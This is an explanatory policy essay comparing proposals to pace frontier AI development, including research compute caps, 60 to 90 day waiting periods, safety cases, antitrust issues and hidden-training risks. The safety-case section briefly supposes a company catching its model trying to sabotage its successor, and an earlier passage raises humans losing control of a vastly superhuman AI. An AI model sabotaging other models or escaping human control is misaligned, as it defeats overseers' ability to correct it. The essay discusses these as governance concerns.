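In late July, employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,386 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about when to slow down could all sign. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. According to a comment published with the letter, pacing will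 work only if it is international, and doing it badly could make things worse.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Less than a week later, Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

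- Each frontier developer admits embedded outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI proposed limits of its own in November. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about eight, and better predictors have lower scores. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it mostly reflects the effects of pretraining. It would be a weak limit by itself because a developer could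 keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles, summarized in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The first is that developers should limit how much smarter than people their systems become, and loosen the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

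Amodei's second essay, published the same day, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

These proposals agree more on terms than on a plan. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack supporters for things the supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits that wouldn't materialize. The AI Futures Project has worked out the most detail, mainly for caps on research compute and for waiting periods.

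### What a research compute cap counts

A research compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including the user, chip type, hours, and the model or data involved. The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities.

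Compute used for training, experiments and generating data counts toward the cap on capabilities compute, as does compute used by the company's own AI agents when they help with any of these. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Serving customers doesn't count unless the company later trains on the results. In the proposal's example, a company initially uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 19% for serving customers. After the slowdown, it uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for customers, and uses more for safety research and detecting misuse.

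In the longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing these figures every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked them. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, so that readers could judge whether it was classifying its work honestly.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid some arguments over what counts as safety research. A company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to safety work whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. It could still do capability research in the published part, but its competitors would get the results too. However, a company may keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to its real models. A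 related weakness appears in Gan's model, where fixing compute shares before anyone knows which safety methods work does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI research accelerates itself, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company's total compute quadruples every year and it cuts the share used for research from 66% to 15%, its research compute returns to the old level after 13 months. A fixed percentage therefore delays growth in research compute by about a year, and regulators would have to keep lowering it to extend the delay.

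The cap may slow research more than that while it lasts, because it also limits AI agents. Under the formula Tadepalli used, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the total would slow software progress to about 51% of its old pace if research labor stayed the same. If agents did all the research and the company had to cut their number in proportion to compute, progress would slow to 23% of its old pace. Tadepalli argues that research compute's large role in Anthropic's recent acceleration is a reason to favor rules that restrict such compute.

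### Whether a cap freezes the ranking

Regulators could cap research compute at the same percentage of each developer's total compute (a proportional cap) or at the same number of chips for every developer (a uniform cap). The table compares a 15% proportional cap with a uniform cap of 150,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. It assumes that Anthropic used 60% of its compute for research before the cap, that the other developers used 50%, and that research labor doesn't change. The percentages in brackets show each developer's pace compared with its pace before the cap.

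| Developer | Research compute before | With a 15% cap | With a 150,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 870,000 | 261,000 (58%) | 150,000 (45%) |
| Google DeepMind | 790,000 | 237,000 (58%) | 150,000 (47%) |
| Anthropic | 710,000 | 179,000 (54%) | 150,000 (50%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 500,000 | 149,000 (58%) | 150,000 (58%) |
| SpaceXAI | 310,000 | 92,000 (58%) | 150,000 (72%) |

The proportional cap preserves most of the gaps in research compute. SpaceXAI would still work at about 63% of OpenAI's pace, so it would keep falling behind, but more slowly. Anthropic, however, would have to give up more than the others because it devotes a larger share of its compute to research. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic in research compute would grow from about 22% to 46%, and its advantage in pace from 9% to 19%. Anthropic's research share has risen since 2025, so a proportional cap would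 hurt it more now.

A uniform cap removes the leaders' advantage in research compute. If SpaceXAI and OpenAI had equal labor, SpaceXAI would keep pace but wouldn't catch up unless it had better ideas or learned from OpenAI's models. A uniform cap therefore comes closer to keeping the gaps between models constant, while a proportional cap lets most of those gaps keep growing. SpaceXAI would probably prefer the uniform cap and OpenAI the proportional one, which could make it hard for them to agree on either.

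Both designs also create incentives to get around them. Under a 15% proportional cap, a developer that rents another 100,000 chips to serve customers can use 15,000 more for research. A uniform cap removes that incentive, but a company might split itself into several developers, each with its own allowance. As developers' fleets grow each year, a uniform cap would also limit research to a smaller share of their chips without regulators having to lower it.

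Companies differ in what they could earn from the compute that a cap frees. Anthropic has had more demand than it can serve, while SpaceXAI would probably have to rent its chips to someone else. If every developer raised the share of its compute that serves customers from 19% to 51% at once, the supply of existing models would rise about 2.7-fold and prices would probably fall. Even Anthropic's revenue would then grow by less than its supply.

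### The 60 to 90 day waiting period

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic is trying out the same idea with its own 14-day rule.

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives a median delay of about two months to full automation of AI research, as well as the 3.5 to five months for nearly all white-collar work. The project assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Lifland calls that generous, since Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer.

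A 90-day wait sets a developer back 30 days if the new model would make research 50% faster, but only about eight if it would make research 10% faster. The leader will usually have the more helpful model, so the same rule would slow the leader more than its followers. This doesn't hold if a follower can use the leader's latest public model for research while the leader is still waiting, so the rule has to cover other companies' models too.

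A rule like this also has to define when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies an exact set of weights. For the next ten days, and perhaps eventually 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. It could continue training the model, because a rule that also stopped training would encourage developers to test fewer versions and let unused research advances build up. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

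In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring developers to release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The public would then have access to each model before it sped up research, and the developer would learn from problems that its own tests had missed. But if Anthropic couldn't safely release a model with strong hacking abilities, it couldn't use that model for research either. That restriction might be acceptable, but it would also pressure the company to release the model too early.

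### How the two designs compare

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project slightly prefer caps to lags. They assess each policy on its own and leave political feasibility out of the main judgment. A cap limits the percentage of compute that goes to capability research. A lag requires the models developers use for research to be a set number of months old, or no more capable than the models they had that many months ago. A related policy, a "freeze", bars models above a fixed level of capability from helping with AI research.

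They find caps "similarly good or slightly better", and think combining them with a lag or freeze would be better still. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag brings longer-term benefits. They think the difference is small enough that supporters should choose whichever has a clearly better chance of becoming law.

The underlying estimates come from the project's forecasting model. One simulation in *How to pace the US frontier* starts when AI has fully automated software engineering. Developers then use 70% of their compute for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for capabilities. The simulation assumes that the safety work also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. It uses two researchers' median assumptions about how fast AI would otherwise progress. The project separately modeled a rule that developers could use only models at least nine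 months old for AI research:

| | Research compute cap | Waiting period or lag |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Compute for capability research | Which models can help with research |
| Recent proposal | 15% of compute | 60 to 90 days |
| Estimated delay, starting in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | 3.5 to 5 months to automating nearly all white-collar work |
| When it slows progress more | At lower capability levels | At higher capability levels |
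| Effect if AI barely speeds up research | Still slows research | Almost none |

The two delays refer to different milestones and to policies of different strictness, so they don't show that caps are inherently stronger. A nine-month lag would delay progress far more than a 90-day one. The last row may matter more politically. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development can accept a waiting period, because they would expect to lose almost nothing by it.

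### Waiting for evidence of safety

Both designs slow a developer down whether or not its next model is dangerous. Pacing by safety case lets a developer proceed once it shows good enough evidence that the next step is safe. OpenAI's second principle works this way. According to elifland and romeo, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger also favors blocking a model's internal use, mostly as part of a system of risk assessment.

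The AI Futures Project describes one version in which several outside groups estimate the risk from each company's plans. The government would require each company to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set limit, such as 1% a month. That is an enormous risk by ordinary standards, since the US aviation regulator allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. As an example of what such rules might achieve, the project gives a 40% total chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a slower transition would need a lower monthly limit to stay at 40%.

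The main advantage of safety cases is that they address the danger directly. If a company catches its model trying to sabotage the next one, withdrawing the model and fixing the problem would be a better response than using 15% less compute. Safety cases also reward a company for choosing a less efficient design that is easier for people to monitor. They can concentrate the delay near the end of the transition, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research, whereas a constant compute cap gains most of its time earlier.

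But regulators would need to estimate risks that nobody knows how to measure well. Companies would press the assessors for favorable answers, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's own risk assessments suggests that this problem is serious. Outside assessors would have less to gain from a favorable result, but a decision that could cost a company billions of dollars would still attract a lot of lobbying. A hostile government could also use vague standards to punish a company it disliked.

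Requiring safety cases can also let research continue while a company waits for approval. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a training run delayed by six months would get about 1.7 times as much out of the same chips. The next model might then be a bigger advance in capability than the one the regulator had held back. A limit on all capability research would avoid much of this overhang.

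In the summer, the AI Futures Project called a well-run system of risk limits its best guess at the ideal, but warned that such a system would need more preparation. By December it was arguing that safety cases were the wrong way to pace development for now. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and deployment, because he thinks relying on its judgment would be better than trusting the companies'. That seems reasonable, because a cap can slow everyone while assessors learn to evaluate safety cases, and regulators can still stop an obviously dangerous model in the meantime.

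### Competition law

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay better models could look like one. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies could avoid most of this difficulty if the government imposed the limit, because they wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

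A compute cap would push companies to sell more access to existing models, whereas a cartel usually restricts supply to raise prices. Customers would still have to wait longer for better models under a cap. A waiting period wouldn't expand supply, but it also wouldn't stop a company from releasing a finished model. These effects don't guarantee that a private agreement would be legal, but lawmakers could consider them when deciding what to permit.

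A company could also start slowing down alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a developer that stops its capability research, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others don't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams without waiting for a common definition. Irving argues that a promise to pause only if others do isn't always easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. To act on such a promise, executives would have to interpret ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do well. A developer that starts alone would still lose some of its lead, but the loss is limited if it sets a date for deciding whether to resume.

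### Hidden training

A developer could join an agreement and continue the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland argues that this threatens nearly every kind of pacing, including waiting periods. An auditor who sees researchers using only an old model in one data center can't rule out that they are using the new one elsewhere. Auditors therefore need a full inventory of a company's chips as well as records of how it uses them. A company might also pay an outside firm to do the work, or label capability research as something else.

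Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error in the reported figures to about 6%, even if companies were trying to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer with a 15% cap on research compute could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rules allowed. By Tadepalli's formula, it would progress about 16% faster. That would be a noticeable advantage in a close race, but the developer would still be much slower than it was without a cap.

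Within one country, the AI Futures Project expects government-backed auditors inside the companies to be enough to verify compliance. Whistleblowers would help, especially if the penalties for lying were severe. An international agreement would need stronger checks, perhaps including devices that monitor traffic between chips, because a government can hide a data center more easily than a company can. The auditors could begin with voluntary disclosures before any limit applied, so that companies could find gaps in the system while they still had little to gain from cheating.

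### The charge that leaders want to lock in their position

Karpf objects that the company proposing to set the pace is "currently winning that AI race", and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leader can gain from a freeze even if its safety concerns are sincere, because it keeps its customers and faces less risk of a competitor releasing something better. Complicated audits would also burden small developers more than large ones.

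The details of the proposals weaken the charge against Anthropic. A proportional cap would slow Anthropic's research more than that of any of its four main American rivals, and a waiting period would be hardest on whichever developer's models do the most research. Amodei also wants a law that the government enforces. He argues that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause even when they comply. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company seeking protection from regulators would be more likely to ask for a federal law that replaced stricter state laws.

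Karpf's question about who sets the rules still applies, because Anthropic and OpenAI know far more about frontier training than most legislators and could shape the definitions in their favor. A company with many safety researchers, for instance, might want a broad definition of safety work. Publishing the definitions and compute figures would make such bias easier to spot.

Lawmakers could also apply the limits only to developers at the frontier. Suppose Meta is six months behind OpenAI and works at 78% of OpenAI's normal pace. If a cap held OpenAI at 58% of that pace and Meta had no cap, Meta would catch up in about two and a half years. Followers would have a real chance to overtake the leaders, provided they accepted the same limits when they reached the frontier. However, more developers would end up close together at the frontier, where each would have less room for caution according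 to Armstrong and colleagues' model.
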